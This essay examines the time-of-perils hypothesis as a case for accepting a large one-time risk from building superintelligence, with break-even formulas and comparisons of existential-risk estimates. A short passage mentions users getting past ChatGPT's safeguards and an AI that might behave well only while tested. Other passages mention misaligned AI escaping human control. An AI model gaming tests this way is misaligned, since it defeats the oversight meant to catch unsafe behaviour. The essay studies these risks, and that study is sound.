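# The Time-of-Perils Hypothesis as a Reason to Accept Higher Risk from Advanced AI

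## Existential risk, one-off risk and the idea of a time of perils

The time-of-perils hypothesis is the claim that the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent disaster, is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity gets through the present period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote of a "time of perils" in the 1990s. Philosophers have mostly discussed the hypothesis as a reason to do more to prevent such disasters. But some people think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and above all superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field), could end the dangerous period. They conclude that a large one-time risk in building it is worth taking, because the alternative is to go on living with the other dangers.

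The conclusion depends on comparing a risk people take once with one they run every year, and the comparison is easy to get wrong without a few definitions.

### Existential catastrophe and yearly risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the chance of one. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes two ways humanity could lose its prospects without going extinct. Civilisation could collapse across the globe and never recover, or the world could become permanently locked into a dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord credited John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) with the first serious attempt to fit the various risks of extinction together, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the idea of existential risk in 2002.

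Bostrom's later definition, which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, refers to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than of human beings specifically. The difference is small for asteroids and possibly large for AI. If AI systems killed all humans and went on to build a flourishing civilisation of their own, the event might fall outside Bostrom's definition, though it would meet a definition based on human extinction.

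A catastrophe can kill billions of people without being existential, so estimates of the two risks should be kept separate. In 1984 the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of the world's people with a war that kills everyone. He judged the second many times worse, because it also prevents every life that would have followed. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have escalated to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10% and 50%, but he writes in *The Precipice* that equating this with the chance of humanity's end would be a large exaggeration.

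A small yearly risk of existential catastrophe produces a large cumulative risk over a long enough period. Let *r* be the chance of existential catastrophe in any one year, and suppose it is the same every year. Humanity avoids catastrophe for *T* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*, so the chance of a catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance over a century is about 9.5%, slightly under the 10% that simple addition would give, because the catastrophe can happen only once. Over a thousand years it is about 63%.

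| Yearly risk | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |

Any constant yearly risk above zero brings the chance of survival toward zero over time. If the risk varies, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the yearly survival chances, so it depends on how fast and how far the risk falls.

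### State risk and transition risk

The formula describes a state risk, which is risk that builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. Asteroid strikes are the simplest example. Unless people learn to deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A transition risk is the one-time chance of existential catastrophe from going through a particular change. The standard example is building advanced AI. If the first superintelligent systems escape human control, their arrival causes the catastrophe, and an extra year before they arrive does not by itself raise the risk.

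The distinction appears to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, mentions some earlier uses. Bostrom calls transition risk "step risk". Ord discusses the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*.

A state risk gives people a reason to leave the vulnerable condition quickly, while a transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or wait, since the danger usually depends on how well people manage the change, not on how long it takes. Problems arise when escaping a state risk requires taking on a transition risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on when to deploy a superintelligent system, gives two examples outside AI. Certain biological capabilities might permanently reduce the danger from disease but briefly raise it while scientists develop them.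 A geoengineering project might permanently lower the risk from climate change but cause a separate catastrophe if engineers botch it.

The background risk, *r*, is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe if nobody builds advanced AI. The transition risk, *p*, is the one-time chance of catastrophe from building it. The post-transition risk, *s*, is the yearly chance of catastrophe afterwards, if humanity survives the transition. Building advanced AI replaces a yearly risk of *r* with a single risk of *p*, followed by a yearly risk of *s*. The argument for accepting a high *p* depends on *r* staying well above *s* for a long time.

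According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. The same framework can therefore support speed or delay, depending on the estimates of the two risks.

The entry *State vs. step risk* also links state risks with natural hazards and transition risks with human-made ones. This link is loose, because nuclear war is human-made but its cumulative probability grows with every year that Russia and the United States keep large arsenals ready to launch. The exception matters here because natural hazards have always been present, so a time of perils consists largely of human-made state risks.

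### The time of perils from Sagan to the present

Sagan set out the idea in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) as a story about many planets. Life forms slowly, intelligence evolves, and some creatures discover that nature has laws and that knowledge of these laws can save or take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations then "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. Sagan also remarked that a species gains the technology to destroy itself and the technology to travel to other planets at about the same time. He gave no probabilities. In his account, civilisations survive through self-restraint rather than through a technology that protects them.

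Parfit expressed a similar idea in *On What Matters* (2011). He held that if humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, it could survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

Ord calls the time of perils the Precipice and dates its start to the first atomic explosion in 1945, when humanity's threat to itself first exceeded the threat from nature. His best guess is that the risk of existential catastrophe was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century and is about one in six in the twenty-first. Spread evenly, these come to roughly 0.01% and 0.18% a year. The second figure can't be used directly as the background risk, because it includes the risk from AI, which Ord puts at about 10% over the century, more than half of his total. He calls the present level of risk unsustainable. At one in six per century, humanity would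 have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Ord infers that the Precipice is unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries, because either people will reduce the risk or the catastrophe will happen.

That inference is sound, but it establishes less than the time-of-perils hypothesis asserts. It shows that high risk cannot last, but not whether the period ends in safety or catastrophe. Ord thinks humanity will probably get through because people can undo dangers that people have created, which is more a reason for hope than a forecast of how they will do it.

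Later definitions differ on whether the hypothesis includes an eventual fall in risk. *Time of perils*, a wiki entry, defines it only as the claim that we now live in a period of unusually high existential risk. Thorstad's version in *High risk, low reward* adds that risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives them. He represents this with a constant high level of risk followed by a constant, much lower one. Only the fuller version can support an argument for accepting a one-time risk, because taking that risk gains nothing if the danger is just as high afterward.

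Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a form of the hypothesis that it finds common among people who worry about AI. On this view, the present danger comes mostly from the possibility of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Aligned AI would be no threat itself and would deal with most of the other threats. Rethink Priorities examined this view as a case for spending on preventing existential risk, and counted 18 premises that it might need. If the view is used instead as a case for building advanced AI, it faces the problem that most of the present danger would also disappear if nobody built it. The argument for taking the risk therefore needs a large danger from other sources.

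### Two neighbouring ideas

Parfit also wrote that we live during the hinge of history, and the phrase now names a separate hypothesis, that people's actions today have an unusually large effect on the long-run future. Danger and influence often go together, since preventing extinction would be one of the most influential things anyone could do. But a generation facing an asteroid it could not deflect would be in great danger and have no influence on the outcome, and a generation might have enormous influence at a time of little danger if it wrote the constitution of a stable world government. Evidence that this century is especially influential is therefore not by itself evidence that existential risk is high, still less that it will later fall.

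Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds, roughly, that continued invention will at some point produce a means of destruction so powerful or so easy to use that it devastates civilisation by default, unless the world has much stronger means of prevention than it has today. He thinks this could happen in synthetic biology, for example, where a discovery might let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. He argues that a civilisation would need real-time worldwide surveillance to be able to cope with any such discovery.

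The vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if the dangerous invention were five hundred years away and the present were quite safe. Taken alone, it suggests that danger will continue, since each new round of invention is another chance of finding something ruinous, even for a world that has survived an earlier discovery. Someone who also holds the time-of-perils hypothesis has to explain what will change to make the danger pass. Better technology alone is not a sufficient answer, because on this view technology is the source of the danger.

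### Existential security

Ord calls the far side of the precipice existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He considers a humanity that cuts its existential risk to 1% per century and holds it there. It would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time our species has already existed. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of surviving would never drop below about 90.5%. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because some achievements, such as durable institutions for managing risk, lower the danger in many later centuries at once.

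*What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, points out that a constant risk will do in place of a steady decline if it is small enough for the time that remains. A yearly risk of one in 100 trillion adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years. A mammalian species typically survives for about a million years. Over that period, a yearly risk of one in ten million would give humanity about a 90% chance of survival, while a yearly risk of one in ten thousand would give it practically none. The higher risk is about what Ord estimates for the twentieth century, averaged over its years.

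These figures indicate how far risk must fall after AI for the time-of-perils hypothesis to hold. A world two or even ten times as safe as today's would be a great improvement but would still fall far short of existential security. That shortfall matters more the more years one counts, so people who care mainly about the next century can be content with a much smaller reduction in risk.

### Why anyone needs a number

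Engineers who want to prove something about an AI system need to know how low its risk should be, though for most other purposes it is enough to say "as low as possible". In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of sufficiently capable AI should have to give a quantitative safety guarantee, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must meet exacting certification standards. They think testing alone cannot provide this guarantee. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while being tested.

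Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does, assuming the world model is right. For example, if the specification rules out any action that leads to a pandemic, the world model would have to describe how the system's outputs could contribute to one, such as through the people who use them, and the verifier would compute an upper bound on the chance that this happens.

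At best, the verifier proves that the system never violates the specification. For a system that acts in an uncertain world, it can more realistically prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and someone must then decide what bound is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", which a society should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The idea comes from safety engineering, where a regulator can limit how often accidents of a given size may happen each year. To show what such discipline can achieve, they report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory.

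The safety criteria for bridges are hard to apply to superintelligence. A limit on accidents per year suits a recurring hazard, because engineers can check it against the record and tighten it after each failure. Building the first superintelligence is a one-time transition, and an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to revise the standard. A specification for it would need to set a maximum probability over a stated period, such as "the chance that this system causes human extinction within the next hundred years is below *x*". The guarantee would also be only as reliable as the world model it is based on.

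No verifier that works with probabilities in an open world could certify an *x* of zero, so a society that insisted on zero would in effect be choosing never to build advanced AI, and it would still face the background risk. The time-of-perils argument suggests setting *x* at the highest transition risk at which building advanced AI still leaves humanity better off than not building it.

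## The argument for accepting a large one-time risk

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains an early version of the argument. If superintelligence is feasible, he wrote, people will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face the risks of building it at some point. But a superintelligence could help reduce or remove other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may escape the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. Bostrom concluded that, to minimise the overall risk, people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

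This version is about the order in which to face the dangers. If the gamble is coming anyway, and its odds are the same whenever people take it, then the size of the risk doesn't affect when to take it, and any background risk is a reason to take it early. So the 2003 argument doesn't show how large a risk would be worth taking if humanity could decline it. Answering that requires comparing building advanced AI with never building it.

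1. The background risk is high. Without advanced AI, humanity faces a substantial chance of existential catastrophe every year.
2. If humanity survives the building of advanced AI, the AI will bring existential risk close to zero and keep it there.
3. Nothing else would do this as soon.
4. The value at stake grows with the length of time humanity can expect to survive.
5. Therefore a large transition risk is worth taking in order to build advanced AI.

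The argument compares two dangers. Bostrom (2026) makes the same comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that people who refuse the gamble still face risk, so the choice is "between different risky trajectories". Whether a "large" risk means 5% or 95% depends on the values of *r* and *s* and on how one counts survival.

### The break-even risk when every year counts

The calculation follows by arithmetic from the definitions of *r*, *p* and *s*. The input figures below are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

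If the chance of catastrophe is *r* in every year, humanity survives for 1/*r* years on average. At a yearly risk of 0.1% that is 1,000 years. If nobody builds advanced AI, then, expected survival is 1/*r*. If people build it now, there is a chance *p* that humanity gets no further years and a chance 1 − *p* that it gets 1/*s* years on average, so expected survival is (1 − *p*)/*s*. Building comes out ahead when

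(1 − *p*)/*s* > 1/*r*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *s*/*r*.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the highest transition risk at which building still beats the alternative. With a background risk of 0.1% a year it takes these values:

| Post-transition risk (*s*) per year | Expected survival after a successful transition | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0% |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 50% |
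| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% |

At the 90% threshold, humanity is lost at once in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth case it lasts ten times as long as it would have without AI, so its average survival time is still 1,000 years. If *s* is no lower than *r*, the break-even risk is zero or negative and no transition risk is worth taking, however dangerous the present world is.

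The threshold depends only on the ratio of *s* to *r*, so a world with a yearly background risk of one in ten million, which AI could cut to one in a billion, has the same 99% threshold as the world in the last row of the table. This is a strange result for an argument that starts from the premise that background risk is high. It arises because the formula counts every future year equally, however distant, and AI could extend this world's expected future a hundredfold, from ten million years to a billion.

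Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a formula of the same structure, with individual people's yearly chance of dying in place of existential risk. This gives a threshold of about 97% for people alive today, but the calculation does not address humanity's long-run survival. In a note to the online version, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but left that for future work that "might never get done".

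### The effect of the horizon

Few people think about expected survival over 100,000 years. Suppose someone cares instead about whether humanity still exists, with its prospects intact, *T* years from now. Without AI the chance of that is (1 − *r*)^*T*, which for small yearly risks is very close to e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718. With AI, humanity has to get through the transition and then through *T* years at the lower risk, which has a chance of (1 − *p*)e^(−*sT*). Building now gives the better chance when

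*p* < 1 − e^(−(*r* − *s*)*T*).

When *s* is near zero, the right-hand side is the chance that a catastrophe would happen within *T* years without AI. The rule then allows a risk from building AI up to that chance. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the thresholds are as follows.

| Horizon (*T*) | *s* near zero | *s* = 0.01% | *s* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
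| 1,000 years | 63% | 59% | 39% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 99.99% | 99.3% |

The horizon matters so much because humanity faces the transition risk once, at the start, while the benefit builds up each year. With *r* at 0.1% and *s* near zero, one year of safety offsets 0.1 percentage points of transition risk. It takes about 10 years to offset a transition risk of 1%, about 105 years to offset 10%, and nearly 700 to offset 50%. Over a century, the post-transition risk hardly matters if it is well below the background risk. Cutting *s* from 0.01% to zero raises the threshold by less than one percentage point.

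So two people can agree on every fact about AI, pandemics and nuclear war and still disagree about whether to accept a transition risk of 30%, because one counts a century and the other a millennium. Evidence about the dangers can't settle that disagreement, since it is about how much the distant future matters. The same is true of disagreements about discounting, which means giving later years less weight. In the formula for expected survival, a yearly discount rate works like an extra yearly risk added to both *r* and *s*. With *r* at 0.1% and *s* at zero, a discount rate of 1% a year lowers the break-even risk from 100% to about 9%, roughly what a horizon of one century gives.

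Caring only about whether humanity survives to the end of the horizon can also give odd results when that date is far off. In the bottom right-hand cell of the table, AI merely halves the yearly risk, yet the threshold is 99.3%, compared with 50% when every year counts. This is because humanity has only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years at the background risk, and about 0.7% at half that risk. Someone who cares only about reaching that year gives no weight to the many centuries humanity would probably have had before then, and so should take almost any gamble to improve the odds.

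Counting the years humanity survives within the horizon avoids this. With *s* near zero, the thresholds are then about 4.8% for a century, 37% for 1,000 years and 90% for 10,000. The figure for a century is about half the earlier one because a background catastrophe comes, on average, about halfway through the century, whereas a failed transition eliminates all of it. The thresholds rise steeply with the horizon under either method.

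### What each premise contributes

The premise that background risk is high supplies the value of *r*. As the ratio implies, a high *r* does not by itself justify a large transition risk when every future year counts, but it matters a great deal when the horizon is limited. At a background risk of one in ten million a year, someone who looks 1,000 years ahead should accept a transition risk of no more than about 0.01%. An obvious objection is that few of the disasters people fear would be existential, in which case *r* may be far below 0.1%.

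**Lasting safety.** The second premise supplies *s*, and it claims both that the risk falls a long way and that it never rises again. Rethink Priorities divides it further. Aligned AI must be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks and to stop any misaligned AI built later. It must also stay aligned indefinitely, no bad actor may ever gain control of it, and there must be no unforeseen dangers. These requirements are partly correlated, since an AI that could handle engineered pandemics would also be more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. Multiplying separate probabilities for them would therefore make the premise look less likely than it is, but each requirement still has to hold for a very long time.

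People sometimes treat this premise as obvious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing early for the many challenges that superintelligence would bring, and considers a sceptical reply that relies on the premise. The reply is that only alignment needs work beforehand, because people could use an aligned superintelligence to solve the other problems. The objection to the premise is that technology that makes a civilisation more capable may keep producing new dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a case of this kind, where extinction risk rises with the output of an economy run by AI, so a constant *s* cannot represent it. In that model, faster growth shortens expected survival, by about 29% when the growth rate doubles.

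Even a long period of safety is worth much less than permanent safety. Suppose AI holds existential risk at zero for a hundred years, and then the risk returns to 0.1% a year. Humanity has avoided one century of background risk, so the break-even risk is 9.5%, whether one cares about survival over the next thousand years or the next million. By contrast, uncertainty about whether the safety would be permanent lowers the break-even risk less than one might expect when the horizon is long.

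**No other way out.** The third premise is easy to overlook because no symbol in the formulas stands for it. It is what allows the calculation to keep the background risk at *r* for the whole horizon in the world without AI. Suppose that humanity would reach the same low risk by some other route after *M* years. For any horizon longer than *M*, the break-even risk is then

1 − e^(−(*r* − *s*)*M*),

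so that the length of the dangerous period takes the place of the horizon. If the period would last another century, the threshold is about 9.5%. If it would last three centuries, the threshold is about 26%. Looking further ahead doesn't raise it.

This is a problem for anyone who accepts the time-of-perils hypothesis in its general form. Sagan described civilisations that survive by limiting what they do, and Ord expects the Precipice to last no more than a small number of centuries, one way or another. If humanity has a fair chance of getting through without advanced AI, the gamble can only save it from the danger it would face in the meantime. Thresholds of 90% or more require the narrower claim that the perils would go on for thousands of years unless AI ended them. Rethink Priorities mentions two other possible exits, space settlement and advanced technologies other than AI, but does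 not estimate how likely either is or how long it would take. Wiser institutions would be a third. Anyone who relies on the third premise has to explain why all of these would fail or come too late.

**Value and survival.** The fourth premise makes longer survival a reason to take the risk. The formula 1 − *s*/*r* assumes that each further year adds the same value. If later years are worth more, because populations grow or lives improve, the threshold rises. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of the future when each century's value grows in proportion to its distance from now, or to the square of that distance. For small risks, the results are roughly proportional to 1/*r*² and 1/*r*³ respectively, and the corresponding break-even risks are 1 − (*s*/*r*)² and 1 − (*s*/*r*)³. An AI that halved the yearly risk would then justify a transition risk of up to 75% or 87.5%, compared with 50%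 if value is constant.

Those results depend on a willingness to risk what one has for a larger but less likely gain. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. The 50% row in the first table is the same coin flip made on behalf of humanity, and under the formula, accepting it is exactly as good as refusing it. One can reply that personal caution is a poor guide, because an individual gets steadily less out of each extra year while a new generation gets as much from its lives as the last one did. That reply requires an impersonal view, which counts the value of possible future people. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, has no reason to accept this reply.

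Economists face the same question when they model a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the planner's risk aversion with a single number. If that number is above one, the planner tolerates very little existential risk, no matter how much AI speeds up growth. At one or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends heavily on the growth rate. This planner weighs consumption rather than years of survival, so the results do not carry over directly, but they suggest that the high thresholds are due in good part to the linear counting in the formulas above.

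### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas treat every existential catastrophe as though it were worth nothing, neither good nor bad. But some permanent dystopias would be worse than extinction. Let *D* be the badness of the average failed transition, measured as the number of good years that would be needed to outweigh it. If catastrophes in the world without AI still count as zero, the break-even risk for expected survival becomes

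(1/*s* − 1/*r*) / (1/*s* + *D*).

With *r* at 0.1% and *s* at 0.01%, this gives a threshold of 90% when *D* is zero, 45% when *D* is 10,000 years and 9% when *D* is 90,000 years. The threshold is clearly sensitive to *D*, which nobody has a good way of measuring. An adjustment can also raise the threshold, since a failed transition might leave people alive and reasonably well off in a world they no longer control. Rethink Priorities notes that misaligned AI might bring widespread suffering, an empty universe or something milder.

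The formulas also treat a year after AI as worth the same as a year before it. Bostrom's 2026 version adds quality weights. If a year after a successful transition is worth *k* times as much as a year without AI, the break-even risk is 1 − *s*/(*kr*). If AI halves the yearly risk, the break-even risk is 50% when life after AI is as good as life without it, 75% when it is twice as good, and zero when it is half as good. Supporters of building AI usually expect a large improvement, including cures for most diseases. But Bostrom warned in 2003 of a false utopia, a state that people now might find attractive but in which something essential to human flourishing has been lost for good. Rethink Priorities adds that the value of a long future also depends on how animals fare and, if any digital minds are conscious, on how they are treated.

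A break-even risk doesn't show who may impose the gamble, either. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objects that Bostrom's recent paper never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for an action of this size. He is criticizing a calculation about people alive today, but his objection applies at least as strongly to one that justifies risking their lives for people in the distant future.

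The last omission matters most in practice. Both formulas compare building now with never building, so a transition risk below the threshold shows only that building now is better than giving up AI for good. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Such a patient should ask, among other things, whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Suppose that the background risk is 0.1% a year, that AI would make humanity almost perfectly safe, and that the transition risk today is 50%. That risk is well below the threshold, which is close to 100% when every year counts. But if ten years of safety work would cut the transition risk to 25%, waiting would add about a 1% chance of catastrophe in the meantime and raise humanity's chance of getting through from 50% to about 74%. In models that include the choice of date,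 such as one that Binder published in 2021, the best transition risk to accept can therefore be much lower than the break-even formulas allow.

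## How high the risk is without advanced AI

The calculations so far used a round figure of 0.1% a year for background risk. Toby Ord's estimates, excluding the risk from AI, imply a figure close to that. Superforecasters' estimates imply a figure about ten times lower. For nuclear war alone, one analyst's estimate is more than a million times lower than Ord's.

### Ord's estimates with AI taken out

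In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates how likely each danger is to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gives AI the highest probability, one in ten. He puts engineered pandemics at one in thirty and natural pandemics at one in ten thousand, figures he also discussed with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum commentary, covers many of his other estimates, including one in a thousand each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, one in fifty for "other" human-made risks, and one in thirty for unforeseen human-made risks.

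If these dangers are independent of one another, the ones other than AI add up to about 8.7% over the century, or 0.09% a year. (Adding AI back gives 17.8%, slightly more than Ord's own total of one in six, so he presumably rounded or allowed for some overlap.)

About 60% of that 8.7% comes from the "other" and "unforeseen" categories. The "other" category covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and natural hazards together contribute only about 0.3%. An estimate of background risk near 0.1% a year therefore depends mostly on engineered pandemics and on dangers that nobody has modelled. Leaving room for surprises is reasonable, since a list made in 1930 would have omitted nuclear weapons, but this gives no particular reason to put the unforeseen risk at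 one in thirty rather than one in three hundred.

Ord warns each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all the non-AI figures were off by that much in the same direction, the background risk could be as low as 0.03% or as high as 0.28% a year. The forum commentary calls even this range surprisingly narrow and suggests that it may still be appropriate to be unsure of the order of magnitude after a decade of research.

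### The forecasting tournament

The 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Their estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 20% and 9%, but most such disasters would not be existential.

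The table converts these figures to yearly rates, assuming that the risk is constant over each period. Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe over a hundred years. The tournament's estimates are for extinction, which it defined as the population falling below 5,000, between 2023 and 2100. On this scale, 0.1% a year is 1,000 in a million.

| Estimate | Chance over the period | Yearly risk, per million |
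|---|---|---|
| Ord: AI | 10% | 1,050 |
| Ord: engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 340 |
| Ord: unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | 340 |
| Ord: other human-made risks | 2% | 200 |
| Ord: nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage (each) | 0.1% | 10 |
| Ord: natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1 |
| **Ord: everything except AI** | **8.7%** | **910** |
| Ord: everything | 16.7% | 1,820 |
| Superforecasters: AI | 0.38% | 49 |
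| Superforecasters: nuclear war | 0.074% | 9.5 |
| Superforecasters: engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters: everything | 1% | 130 |
| Experts: nuclear war | 0.55% | 71 |
| Experts: everything | 6% | 790 |
| Vasco Grilo: nuclear war | 0.00000006% (100 years) | 0.000006 |

Subtracting AI risk from the superforecasters' total leaves roughly 0.6%, or 80 in a million a year. This is only a rough estimate, because medians for separate questions need not add up, and nuclear war and engineered pathogens together account for less than 0.1%. The experts' total is close to Ord's non-AI figure, but it includes AI, the subject on which experts and superforecasters differed most. The experts' implied risk without AI is therefore probably well below 790 in a million a year.

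Forecasters also disagree about which dangers are greatest. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord considers the existential risk from engineered pandemics about thirty times as great as that from nuclear war. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war is more than five times Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from it, even though existential catastrophe is the broader category.

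The tournament gives little reason to prefer the experts' forecasts to the superforecasters', or the reverse. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk tournament*, which checked 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. Accuracy over three years is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. The experts may also have been an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out.

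Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it. Medians also don't show that some forecasters firmly disagreed. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 10 of 161 forecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

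### Six in a trillion

Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, has proposed a much lower figure of his own for nuclear war, about 6 in a trillion a year. He began by multiplying three numbers:

- a 1.3% yearly chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, which he derived from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus;
- a 4.2% chance that the world would then produce too little food, which he got from a simulation of how many weapons would follow, how many would strike cities and how much soot would reach the stratosphere;
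- a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage would cause extinction.

The product is about 5.5 in ten billion. Grilo had also derived a much lower figure, about 6 in 100 trillion, from the record of deaths in past wars. He then took the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is 6 in a trillion.

The choice of average makes a large difference. Someone who gave each figure a 50% chance of being right should take the ordinary average, which is about 2.8 in ten billion, or 47 times higher. A critic in *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?* objects more generally that giving almost any weight to models with higher probabilities would produce a much higher estimate. Grilo answers that a model's predictions should affect how much weight it gets, and that a high extinction risk fits badly with the history of war.

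The one-in-a-million step is also weak. Grilo based it on the typical million-year lifespan of a mammal species, but that gives the chance of extinction in an average year, and the calculation needs the chance in a year of worldwide famine. He argues that humans are so much better protected than other mammals that only such a famine would make them as vulnerable as an ordinary species.

Grilo's critics also doubt that the record of past wars can support such a low estimate. A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction* notes that about a third of the dataset covers wars before 1900, when no war could have spread over several continents as the Second World War did. Another critic, Linch, argues in the model-uncertainty discussion that a few hundred data points cannot distinguish between statistical distributions that give similar probabilities for ordinary wars but very different ones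 for the worst wars. Grilo replies that humans have existed for less than a million years or so, yet nobody would say that a newborn has a one-in-a-million chance of growing tall enough to reach the Sun. Linch answers that biology rules out such a person, whatever the statistics on height, and that no comparable theory rules out extinction through war. Linch's objection to such an extremely low estimate seems right to me, but Linch also admitted to having no satisfactory alternative model.

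One commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* guesses that the direct risk from nuclear war is around one in a million over the next century, a thousand times lower than Ord's figure and more than a thousand times higher than Grilo's. The same discussion raises the possibility that an all-out war would lead countries to use biological weapons and AI alongside nuclear ones. Ord's figure also includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, which Grilo's leaves out, though Grilo thinks recovery from a collapse is extremely likely.

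### What the disagreement does to the background risk

Even if nuclear war posed no existential risk, Ord's non-AI total would fall only from 8.7% to 8.6%. The larger disagreement is over engineered pathogens, where Ord's figure is more than 300 times the superforecasters', although his covers more outcomes and a longer period. An earlier analysis, *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo 2022), gave synthetic biology about a third of the relative importance that Ord did, a much smaller gap.

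For someone who counts survival over a fixed period and expects AI to make humanity almost perfectly safe, Ord's non-AI figure implies that the highest AI risk worth accepting is about 9% over a century and 60% over a millennium. The superforecasters' residual risk of 80 in a million per year gives 0.8% and 8%.

When every future year counts, a low background risk makes the necessary ratio of post-transition to background risk harder to reach, though it does not lower the threshold directly. If humanity's total risk without AI were as low as 6 in a trillion a year, the world after AI would have to be even safer, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify confidence in that.

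### Counting the risk from AI twice

Ord's total of one in six includes the risk from AI. Using it as the risk without advanced AI therefore counts the AI risk twice, once as a danger of building AI and again as a danger that AI would remove.

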